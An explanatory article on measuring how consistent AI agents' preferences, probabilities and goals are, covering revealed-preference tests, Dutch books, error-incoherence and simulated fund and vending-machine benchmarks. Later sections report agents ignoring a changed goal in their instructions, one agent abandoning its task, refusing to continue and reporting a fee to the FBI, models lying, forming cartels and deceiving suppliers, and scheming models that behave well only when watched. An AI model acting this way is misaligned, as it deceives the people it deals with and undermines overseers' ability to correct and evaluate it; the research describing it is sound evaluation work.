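Counting reversals gives a slip between two nearly equal options the same weight as a choice that wastes half a budget. Developers need to tell these apart to decide whether an agent is reliable enough for a job. Economists have a measure that does this for choices under a budget, and a similar one exists for probabilities.

### Choices under a budget

Economists infer what a shopper prefers from what they bought and what they could have bought instead, a method called revealed preference. If someone buys bundle A when bundle B would have cost no more, they like A at least as much as B. If B would have cost less, they strictly prefer A, since they could have bought B and had money left over for something else.

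An agent with 10 to spend on two goods might always buy only the more expensive one. It would then buy five units of the second good, or (0,5), when the goods cost 1 and 2, and five of the first, or (5,0), when they cost 2 and 1.

| Prices | Bundle bought | Its cost | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | (0,5) | 10 | 5 |
| (2,1) | (5,0) | 10 | 5 |

The first purchase reveals a strict preference for (0,5) over (5,0), and the second reveals the opposite.

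The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including those that run through a chain of purchases. Let xₜ be the bundle an agent buys at prices pₜ in purchase t, and let pₜ·xₛ be the cost of bundle xₛ at those prices. The agent directly reveals a preference for xₜ over xₛ if pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ. GARP requires that, if the agent reveals a preference for xₜ over xₛ, directly or through a chain, xₜ cost at least as much as xₛ when the agent bought xₛ.

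In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function explains all of them, with every purchase being the best the agent could afford. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, sets out the test behind the theorem. It looks for a utility uₜ for each bundle, and a positive number λₜ for the value of extra money at the time, such that for every pair of purchases

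uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ)

In the example, the first purchase requires u₂ − u₁ ≤ −5λ₁, which makes u₂ smaller than u₁. The second requires u₁ − u₂ ≤ −5λ₂, which makes u₁ smaller than u₂, so no numbers satisfy both inequalities.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns preferences over every possible lottery, which nobody could test in full. Afriat's theorem provides a test that needs only a finite list of choices. If a model passes, its choices are consistent with maximizing some utility function, although many different functions may fit.

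### The efficiency index

GARP is a pass-or-fail test. Afriat's efficiency index, also called the critical cost efficiency index, measures how large an inconsistency is by ignoring comparisons where the difference in cost is small. At efficiency level e, a purchase reveals a preference over another bundle only if that bundle would have cost at most a fraction e of what the agent spent. The index is the highest e at which no contradiction remains.

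The agent that buys the more expensive good could have bought the other bundle each time for 5 out of its budget of 10, so the contradiction lasts until e falls to 0.5, which is the agent's index. This is usually taken to mean that the agent may be wasting up to half its money. An agent with a weaker preference for the more expensive good might buy (2,4) and then (4,2). These choices also violate GARP, but the other bundle would have cost 8 each time, so the index is 0.8.

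A single bad contradiction can determine the index, so an agent that contradicts itself once in 25 purchases may score the same as one that does so constantly. The index can also understate a contradiction. If an agent spends 10 on each of two purchases, and the bundle it chose in the other purchase would have cost 5 in the first and 9.50 in the second, the index is 0.95, because dropping the second comparison removes the contradiction. Andrews adds that an agent can violate GARP and still score 1 when two bundles cost exactly the same, though testers can avoid such ties by drawing prices at random.

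An alternative is to measure how much money a trader could make from the agent with a money pump. In the example, the trader buys (5,0) for 5 at the first prices and sells it to the agent for 10 at the second, then buys (0,5) for 5 at the second prices and sells it to the agent for 10 at the first. The trader keeps 10 of the 20 that the agent spends. This measure is above zero exactly when GARP fails, but a tiny change in what the agent buys can make it jump.

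### What language models score

Language models do very well on the simplest versions of this test. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 divided budgets in decisions about risk, time, other people and food. Its average index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than that of people who did the same tasks.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, tested how far such scores depend on the format. Four models divided 100 points in each of 25 rounds, either between two accounts of which only one would pay out, or between themselves and someone else. The rate at which points turned into money changed from round to round. In the standard format, the model answered one round at a time and could see its earlier answers. Each cell gives the average index for risk and then for sharing:

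| Model | Standard format | All 25 rounds in one prompt | Choice from 21 listed splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000, 0.994 | 0.999, 1.000 | 1.000, 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000, 0.999 | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953, 0.968 | 0.841, 0.756 | 0.853, 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980, 0.994 | 0.739, 0.889 | 0.902, 0.916 |

People's average scores range from 0.86 to 0.98 in comparable experiments. The two large models scored close to 1 in every format. When the two small models had to make all their decisions at once, three of their four scores fell below the human range. Telling a model to act as a person of a certain age, gender or occupation had no significant effect.

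*Economic Rationality under Specialization* (Wen, 2025) reports the opposite for occupations. OpenAI's o1-mini had an index of 0.13 when it played a biotechnology expert and 0.30 when it played an economist. These figures deserve little weight, because the paper also reports an index of 0.873 for GPT-3.5 in the original experiment, where Andrews reports more than 0.997.

An agent can get a perfect score by following a simple rule, such as always spending half its money on each good, so scores near 1 don't necessarily conflict with the many contradictions found in other tests. The tests that produce these scores also use only two goods, and with two goods, any set of contradictory purchases includes two that contradict each other directly. They therefore can't detect an agent whose choices conflict only in cycles of three or more. Andrews expects tests with more goods and more budgets to be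 more demanding.

In *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, Crawford and Pless (2026) applied revealed preference to the barcode records of 1,664 Danish households, each of which bought about 490 different products in a year. By this measure, the households wasted almost half of their day-to-day budgets on average, far more than people do in the laboratory. Part of the difference may come from having many more purchases to compare. Still, a shopping agent that scores 1.000 on two accounts could do much worse in a supermarket.

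Models struggled to stay consistent in a test with five dimensions. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2024) asked 39 models how much they agreed with five statements, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 161 rounds, a model picked one of 100 listed sets of answers, where agreeing more with one statement meant agreeing less with another. Only seven models were more consistent than 95% of simulated models that chose at random from the same lists, and about two would pass by luck. One of the seven was Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, so passing did not require a large model.

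The short lists may explain some of the failures, since a model can look inconsistent when its preferred answer is missing. Wang, Yao and colleagues also found that small models scored lower when the options were listed. Seror's test differs from theirs in topic, format and number of dimensions, so we can't tell which of these differences made Seror's harder.

### Allowing for random choice

The efficiency index treats every purchase as a firm decision, but a language model may choose differently the next time it sees the same options. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, measure inconsistency in a way that allows for this. They let a model draw a new ranking of the options each time it chooses and pick the highest-ranked one available, as long as the probability of each ranking doesn't depend on which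 options are on offer. Its choices can then vary a great deal, but adding an option to a menu never makes it choose any of the others more often. The score is the distance between the observed choice rates and the closest rates this process could produce.

Two models were asked to buy one of 18 Apple Watches, using 8,807 menus that were each presented 2,000 times with the options in random order. The distance was 13.4 for GPT-6 Luna and 7.2 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. A distance of 13.4 would result if about ten percentage points of the choices in every menu went to the wrong watch, and 7.2 corresponds to about five. Both distances are far too large to be explained by random variation between answers, so both models' preferences between watches depended on what else was on the menu.

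### Contradictory probabilities

An agent that plans under uncertainty also needs probabilities, and these can contradict each other too. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. If the agent will pay what it thinks a bet is worth, someone can sell it a ticket on each outcome that pays $1 if that outcome happens. The agent pays $1.10 for the two tickets and gets back only $1. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets priced at the agent's own probabilities that guarantees it a loss.

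The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is consistent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the size of the best Dutch book as a measure of inconsistency. A computer searches for the stakes b₁, b₂, … that give the largest guaranteed profit:

maximize the smallest value, over all outcomes j, of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

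Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. A negative stake is a bet against the event. The limit on the total stake keeps the profit finite. This is a linear program, which computers can solve exactly and quickly.

In one of their cases, a model forecast a stock's return for the next day, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1. These add up to 0.7833, but it gave 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The best Dutch book puts a third of a unit on each event:

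| Bet | Money now | Payout if −1 to 0 | Payout if 0 to 1 | Payout otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For "−1 to 0" | −0.1333 | +0.3333 | 0 | 0 |
| For "0 to 1" | −0.1278 | 0 | +0.3333 | 0 |
| Against "−1 to 1" | +0.2722 | −0.3333 | −0.3333 | 0 |
| Total | +0.0111 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the bettor keeps 0.0111 per unit staked. This number is also the smallest amount by which the probabilities can all move to become consistent. Raising the first two by 0.0111 and lowering the third by the same amount gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, where the first two sum to the third, apart from rounding.

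### Results for fifteen models

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-days, each a single stock on one date in late 2025. Each model saw the stock's last 60 daily returns and had to forecast the next one. The four possible ranges for the return give 14 events to ask about, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. Each question went to a separate session, as it would if different users had asked.

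The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2, almost a hundredfold difference. For Mistral, this means making its forecasts consistent would typically require moving at least one probability by 20 percentage points. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores, which average the squared gap between a forecast and what happened, ranging from 0.197 to 0.216.

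More consistent models were also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, so the measure is useful when the answer isn't known yet. When Andrews and Sarkar asked for forecasts of returns two, five and ten years ahead, they could score them immediately, and found average profits of 0.0070 to 0.0080. But the correlation comes from 15 models and one kind of forecast, and some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would improve their accuracy.

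Little of GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency was random. It gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, and averaging the repetitions reduced the profit only modestly.

### Linked questions

An agent with a complex plan has to consider many events together, such as a repair finishing on time and a supplier delivering the same day. Andrews and Sarkar tested GPT-OSS-120B on such combinations by asking about two stocks, first separately and then together. Adding the 16 joint events, such as both stocks falling sharply, raised the average profit by 0.0024, which is more than the model's score for a single stock.

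Adding questions can never lower this measure, because a bettor can always ignore the new ones. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the questions were linked. Every set had four questions about stock A's return and four joint questions about stocks A and B. In the linked sets, the joint questions covered A falling sharply while B falls sharply, falls slightly, rises slightly or rises sharply. These are all the ways A can fall sharply, so their probabilities must add up to the probability that A falls sharply. In the other sets, the joint questions concerned different events, so their probabilities didn't have to add up this way.

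The linked sets raised the profit by 0.0010 for two stocks and by 0.0021 in a similar comparison of two days. This is direct evidence that more complex decisions expose more contradictions, even when the number of questions stays the same. The model need not have become more careless, because errors of the same size do more damage when more of the answers have to fit together, as they do in an agent's long plan. The increases are only a fraction of a percentage point, and Andrews and Sarkar measured them in one of the most consistent models they tested.

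### Irrelevant details and separate sessions

The wording around a question often affected inconsistency more than the links between questions did. Andrews and Sarkar added short personal notes to the prompt, such as that the user had just had coffee or that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of these notes significantly increased inconsistency, sometimes about tenfold. The largest increases came from the notes that the user felt optimistic and that their gut feeling was a probability of around 70%.

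A remark about 70% could cause contradictions by pulling every answer towards that number. If a model would otherwise give an event and its opposite 0.5 each, and the remark raises both to 0.55, the two probabilities no longer add up to 1. Inconsistency also rose when the prompt included useful information, such as the company's name, a news headline or an explanation of a forecasting procedure. It fell when the prompt listed how often past returns had landed in each range.

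Asking all 14 questions in one prompt nearly eliminated the problem. Filbry and colleagues found a similar effect in forecasts of political, economic and other events. When they asked related questions in separate chats, they could make a Dutch book in more than half of cases for almost every combination of model and type of contradiction. In a single chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. These models can apparently keep their probabilities consistent when they see their earlier answers. Several copies of an agent working on one project lack this advantage unless they share a record of their estimates.

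In the budget tests, by contrast, putting everything in one prompt made small models less consistent. The models could already see their earlier choices in the standard format of those tests, so a single prompt made the task harder without giving them extra information.

### Beliefs and objectives

Probabilities express what an agent expects, not what it wants. An agent that only prefers more money to less has consistent preferences, but if it assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two mutually exclusive outcomes, it will lose money by betting on both at those odds. Retraining its preferences would not help, because the mistake is in its beliefs. Two agents with identical, consistent probabilities can also pursue opposite goals.

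Beliefs and preferences can also each look fine on their own and fail to fit together. Imagine an agent buying tickets that pay $1 if it rains tomorrow and tickets that pay $1 if it stays dry:

| Money to spend | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $2 | $1 | 4 rain, 2 dry |
| $20 | $1 | $1 | 9 rain, 11 dry |

These purchases satisfy GARP, because the agent couldn't have afforded the second bundle the first time. But if an extra dollar is never worth more to the agent when it is richer, buying more rain tickets at twice the price makes sense only if rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. The second purchase makes sense only if dry weather is at least as likely as rain. Unless the forecast changed between the purchases, no single belief about the weather explains both.

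The economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found the exact condition under which one set of beliefs and one utility function can explain a list of such purchases. Andrews turned this condition into a score between 0 and 1, like the efficiency index. He found no study that had applied this kind of test to language models, although planning agents depend on combining beliefs with a utility function.

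### Comparing scores

A model can get a perfect consistency score and still make bad decisions. For example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is consistent but badly wrong.

Scores are also comparable only when they come from the same questions. Adding budgets can lower the efficiency index but never raise it, so a model tested on 25 budgets has an advantage over one tested on 161. The Dutch-book measure divides the profit by the total stake, so the same gap in probabilities scores lower when exploiting it takes more bets. In the stock example, the probabilities were off by 0.0334 in total, and spreading the stake over three bets gave a profit of 0.0111. If the same gap lay between one event and its four parts, the bettor would need five bets and the profit would be 0.0067. A contradiction spread over many steps of a plan can therefore score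 lower than an equally large one between a few forecasts.

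## Checking consistency across repeated runs and long tasks

Testers run an agent many times from the same starting point and compare the results to see whether it pursues the same goal each time. They also give it a goal at the start of a long task and check whether its actions still serve that goal many steps later.

### Error-incoherence

Suppose the right result is 10 and a tester runs an agent four times. The average squared distance from 10 is the same in every row of this table:

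| Results of four runs | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 10, 10, 10, 14 | 11 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 8, 12, 8, 12 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The bias is the distance between the average result and the target. The variance is the average squared distance between each run and the average result. Together they make up the whole error:

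error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. With several questions, the tester adds up the variances and divides by the sum of the errors, so questions with large errors count most. The score doesn't depend on the overall size of the errors. If the correct answer is 10, runs of 9.9, 10.1, 9.9 and 10.1 score 1, although they are all nearly right.

For software tasks, Hägele and colleagues check which of a set of tests the agent's code passes, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. If the code passes a test with probability q, the bias is 1 − q and the variance is q(1 − q), which gives

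error-incoherence = q(1 − q) / [(1 − q)² + q(1 − q)] = q

A test that the code passes 90% of the time scores 0.9, and one that it never passes scores 0, even if the code fails in a different way each time. So a low score on pass-or-fail tests doesn't show that the agent keeps making the same mistake.

### The 2023 survey

Much of the worry about advanced AI is that a system will consistently pursue a badly chosen goal. In a 2023 blog post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein doubted that greater intelligence makes a system more consistent, since people are intelligent and constantly work against their own aims. He recruited 14 scientists, some of whom listed 60 AI models, animals, famous people and organizations. Five scientists ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, which he described as how well a single, self-consistent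 set of goals explains what something does.

Among living creatures, organizations and AI models alike, those that raters ranked higher on intelligence tended to rank lower on coherence. Raters mostly agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the coherence question differently. They may also have judged some behaviour incoherent only because they couldn't see the reason for it.

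Sohl-Dickstein added that a smarter system could be less coherent and still more effective. He suggested multiplying a system's total capability by the share it applies coherently. By that measure, a system with a capability of 100 that applies 30% of it coherently scores 30, while one with a capability of 20 that applies 90% scores 18.

### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, measured models' behavior rather than relying on opinions. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and multiple-choice questions about safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. When they sorted the questions by the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took, error-incoherence rose with length in every setting.

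Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the team also split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The two halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, so length alone is not the cause. The team thinks models with a larger budget may be better at going back and correcting themselves.

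One critic suggested that longer arguments would lead to more varied answers whoever was reasoning. A short argument can make only a few of the listed answers look plausible, while a long one can support almost any of them. Splitting the answers at the median can't rule this out. The correlation is still useful to testers, who can expect an agent's errors to be less repeatable when it reasons for unusually long.

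It is harder to say what will happen on much longer tasks. Hägele and colleagues point out that variance typically builds up over a series of actions unless something corrects it. But a small repeated error also builds up, and its square grows faster. Suppose each step adds an independent random error with a variance of 1, plus a fixed error of 0.1 that always goes in the same direction:

| Steps | Variance | Bias² | Error-incoherence |
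|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.09 |

In this simple model, errors become less random as the task gets longer, which is the opposite of the trend in the experiments. That trend may therefore not hold for tasks a hundred times as long.

The steps in a real run also affect each other. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that models lost track of the state of a problem in 3.1% of reasoning steps that followed a correct step and in 8.9% of those that followed an error. Mistakes can therefore cluster within a run even when they differ between runs, but error-incoherence measures only the differences between runs.

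### Larger models

A larger model can make smaller errors and still have higher error-incoherence. If bias² falls from 4 to 1 and variance falls only from 4 to 2, total error drops from 8 to 3, but error-incoherence rises from 0.50 to 0.67.

The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, error-incoherence fell on easy general-knowledge questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest ones was noisy. A critique of the paper, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, cites the results for Google's Gemma 3 models, where error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group.

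The clearest increase came from an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small language models to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function,

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

where b is the lowest point and the matrix A sets how steep the bowl is in each direction. The model reads its current position as a string of digits, writes the next step and continues from wherever that step leads. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. The team concluded that models learn the correct objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

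According to the critique, the small models' bias came from a lack of ability. They got stuck partway rather than heading for the wrong place. All the training examples also led to the right place, so the experiment can't show how a capable model with a wrong goal would behave.

According to the critique, most of the experiments show that coherence stays the same or improves with size. One of the paper's co-authors replied that incoherence clearly increases in two of the three main comparisons and that the third is mixed. But those two are the 2023 survey of opinions and the artificial task, so only the mixed result comes from ordinary language models.

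### Disputes over the measure

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that error-incoherence has little to do with the usual meaning of incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score almost 1 even though it rarely errs. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would score 0. The co-author accepted the second example but thought the first described a fairly safe model, because any wrong goals it pursued would differ from one copy to the next. Another critique, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the finding about longer reasoning but argues that a single score combines failures with different causes and remedies.

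Hägele and colleagues changed their wording in response. In an earlier abstract, they wrote that models become more incoherent the longer they reason and act. In the current abstract, they write that the models' failures become more incoherent, and they have mostly replaced "incoherence" with "error-incoherence". In the accompanying blog post, they changed "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" to "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent". They still predict in the paper that future AI systems will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

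The experiments give only limited support for that prediction, because every task used to measure bias had a known right answer. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can say about open-ended goals and hidden objectives. The critique adds that they assume away scheming models, which hide their own goals. The co-author replied that scheming would show up as bias, since the model would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. But that is true only if the model acts on its goal during the test, because a model that behaves well whenever it is observed adds nothing to the measured bias or variance.

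Training can also create bias by rewarding the wrong thing. The paper splits bias into how far the model departs, on average, from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the developers intended. As models improve, variance and the first kind of bias may shrink towards zero, but a mistake in the training objective would remain. A very capable model could then have low error-incoherence because nearly all its remaining error comes from a badly chosen reward.

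Reasoning models also appear to repeat their errors. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) looked at questions where a model's most common answer was wrong, and measured how many of the wrong answers agreed. Agreement was higher in models built for reasoning. The study shows that different chains of reasoning can lead to the same wrong answer, but not how common repeated mistakes are overall, because choosing questions this way favours them.

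### Measuring goal drift

Comparing the final results of several runs can miss a change that happens the same way every time. Suppose a tester asks a purchasing agent, at the start and end of two runs, how much it would pay to get a delivery one day sooner:

| | Run 1, start → end | Run 2, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | $50 → $50 | $90 → $90 |
| Agent B | $50 → $90 | $50 → $90 |

Agent A has a different priority in each run but keeps it throughout that run. Agent B's priority changes during every run, but both runs end with the same answer, so a tester who looked only at the end would think the agent was consistent. To detect goal drift, the tester has to measure the agent's choices at several points during each run.

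*Technical Report* (2025) tested whether an agent kept to its assigned goal while managing a simulated investment fund. The goal was either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies the fund invested in. Each step covered one quarter of a year, in which the agent received prices and could buy and sell shares. News articles and emails from stakeholders pushed it towards the other goal without telling it to change. The drift score is the drop in the share of the budget that went into stocks suited to the assigned goal, compared with a run without this pressure. If the share was 80% without the pressure and 60% with it, the score would be 0.2.

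The four models in that study are now old. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Telling the agent that this was its only goal, and that it should ignore the other, significantly reduced drift in every case. Some of the original drift may therefore have come from a reasonable reading of vague instructions, since a fund manager would normally pay attention to complaints from investors.

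In a harder version, the agent had instructions to pursue profit temporarily, as a means to an end, and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of just 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, and after 64 quarters it showed only a slight failure to sell the ones it already held. In general, the agents drifted more by failing to sell unsuitable shares than by buying them, so a tester who counted only new purchases would have missed much of the drift.

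The team then tested whether the length of the text or its content caused the drift. Replacing the profit phase with equally long filler produced little drift. Keeping the messages to the agent but replacing its replies with nonsense produced more drift, especially in models that had drifted before. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

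### Drift inherited from another agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* found that even a reliable agent can continue the drift it sees in a weaker agent's history. The study used the same simulated fund, with profit as the main goal. It tested five newer models in seven versions, because two of the models were run both with and without extended reasoning. It first put each version under pressure for 30 quarters.

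The researchers then had each version take over from GPT-4o mini after 30 quarters in which it had drifted. In a variation, GPT-4o mini first had to pursue low emissions for 16 or 32 quarters and then switch to profit, and the new model took over ten quarters after the switch. Each model had ten quarters to get back to the assigned goal:

| Test | Versions that reliably kept or returned to the goal |
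|---|---|
| Direct pressure for 30 quarters | All seven |
| Takeover after 30 quarters under pressure | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini |
| Takeover after a switch at quarter 16 | GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning |
| Takeover after a switch at quarter 32 | GPT-5.1 |

After the first kind of takeover, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning usually moved even further from the goal. Other models recognized the goal but didn't fully act on it. GPT-5-mini recovered fully after this kind of takeover only when the instructions stated explicitly that the whole budget included shares it already held. In the longest test, most models put new money into profitable shares but kept the low-emission shares they had inherited, so their scores partly reflect the portfolio they took over.

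Every agent that took over after direct pressure was given the same GPT-4o mini record, so the results don't show how often other records would have this effect. Still, an agent that passes a test from a clean start may fail when it continues another agent's work, which matters for long projects that involve handovers.

After 15 quarters, another test changed the goal in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) from profit to emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profit. These two models behaved consistently but against their instructions, so people may be unable to redirect an agent that never drifts.

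The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Messages and patient deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. The drift score is the share of possible ordering mistakes the agent made. With two insured and two uninsured patients, there are four possible mistakes, so putting one uninsured patient ahead of one insured patient scores 0.25. Only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift after taking over from GPT-4o mini under pressure. The score measures how far an agent departs from its assigned goal, not whether the goal is good, and many people would prefer an agent that drifted here.

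The newest models in these tests date from 2025, and each simulation had two opposing goals with a fairly clear right choice at every step. The results therefore don't show how current models handle goals that only partly conflict.

### A lost goal and a goal attached to the wrong object

An agent that stops serving its goal may have lost the goal, or it may be applying it to the wrong object. Suppose a manager asks an agent to reduce the emissions of fund A. If the agent starts maximizing the fund's profit instead, it has lost the goal. If it reduces the emissions of fund B, it has kept the goal but applied it to the wrong fund. Repeating the goal might help in the first case, but in the second the agent needs a reliable record of which fund the goal is about.

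Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, built an agent that scores two kinds of failure separately. At each step of a puzzle game, ordinary software compares the agent's action with a plan. It records a binding error if the agent takes the planned kind of action on the wrong object, and an abandoned plan if the agent follows neither the planned action nor the planned target.

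When Arjmandi removed the part of the software that stores and supplies the plan, the abandonment rate rose from 0.00 to 1.00, while the rate of binding errors stayed at 0.00. But the agent could no longer see the plan that the software was comparing it with, which means the test's design caused much of this increase. There were only three runs per condition, one of which gave no usable score, and the agent completed no levels in 52 runs across the project.

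Removing the part that keeps goals attached to their objects changed neither rate, because other software already blocked actions on the wrong object. The experiment therefore shows how to score the two failures but not how often ordinary agents fail in each way. A tester can use the same method in longer tasks by recording each action an agent takes and the object it acts on.

### Running a simulated business

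Simulated businesses test an agent over far more steps. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent started with $500 and ran a vending machine, ordering stock by email, setting prices and paying a $2 daily fee. Each part of the job was simple, but a run could use more than 20 million tokens. Over five runs, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 in money and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. The model's worst run ended with $476 and no sales.

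In many failed runs, the agent believed that a delivery had arrived when it was still on its way. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't find its stock, declared the business closed and reported the daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. It then refused to continue. A false belief had led it to abandon its goal, so correcting the belief early might have saved the run.

Running out of memory doesn't fully explain the failures. The agents could see only the last 30,000 tokens of their history, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after reaching that limit. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) explain in *The Horizon Gap* that the number of steps in a task, the amount of text a model can process at once and the information a system keeps between steps are independent. Testers should therefore vary them separately. For example, if an agent fails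 only when software summarizes its history, the summary may have left out the goal.

Current models do far better. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, adds complications such as adversarial suppliers. On the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 with a spread of $1,074 either way, while Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 with a spread of $2,094. The spread is more informative about consistency than the average is, but it reflects differences in both priorities and luck. Testers also can't calculate error-incoherence from it, because nobody knows the highest possible balance.

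The average score also depends on business skill. Novak (2026), in *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day*, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.6 after Anthropic removed training in business skills and in dealing with hostile agents. Opus 5 made more money but lied, formed illegal cartels and refused refunds. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than Opus 5, and all three new models deceived suppliers. A model can therefore score high by consistently pursuing profit through dishonest means, and a newer model's lower score doesn't mean its objectives are less consistent.

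Agents outperform people in some simulations but not in others. *MerchantBench* had eight models run an online shop for 365 simulated days, where the effects of many decisions appeared only later. The best set-up ended with net assets equal to 27.3% of the human participants' average. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails, and describes newer tests that also track progress and trace gains and losses to particular actions. A tester could use records from such tests to check whether an agent gave the same weight to cash, stock and customer complaints throughout the year.

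Long simulations are also harder to interpret when a model recognizes that it is being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on Andon Labs' findings, says that Claude Fable 5.2 knew it was in a test and recalled details of the paper behind it. The model believed that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and that customers' complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders and finished twelfth. Its caution may have come from its beliefs about the test, so the low score doesn't show that it would lose track of its goal in a real business. Testers can reduce this problem by building long tests from the agent's own past work, with real records, ordinary interruptions and handovers from other agents.

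## Finding where an inconsistency comes from

Developers need to know what causes a contradiction before they can fix it. Averaging more answers reduces random noise but doesn't resolve a conflict between two rules, and new training data is wasted if the model tends to pick whichever option comes first. One model can have several of these problems at once, so testers should start with the causes that are easiest to rule out.

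### Random sampling

A model that picks its words partly at random will sometimes choose the option it usually rejects. If it chooses A over B 60% of the time, the majority of five answers will wrongly favour B about 32% of the time, and the majority of 101 answers about 2% of the time. Circular preferences caused by sampling mostly involve options that are nearly tied. They tend to disappear as the tester repeats the questions, so a circular preference that becomes clearer with more answers has another cause.

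Chawla and colleagues used a condition called strong stochastic transitivity to separate noise from structure. Under this condition, a model that picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time must pick A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. If the rates are 60% and 70%, the model must pick A over C at least 70% of the time. If it does so only 55% of the time, the shortfall is 15 percentage points.

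Small shortfalls also occur by chance. To find out how large a shortfall chance could produce, the team calculated each option's Borda count, which is its average win rate against all the others. They then fitted a curve that predicts the result of a comparison from the difference between the two options' Borda counts, requiring only that the curve never fall as the difference grows. They simulated 1,000 sets of answers from this curve and compared the simulated shortfalls with the real ones.

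The team tested seven models on four tasks with 50 options each. The models judged which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city had more people and which radioactive isotope had the longer half-life. In nearly every case, the shortfalls were too large to be noise.

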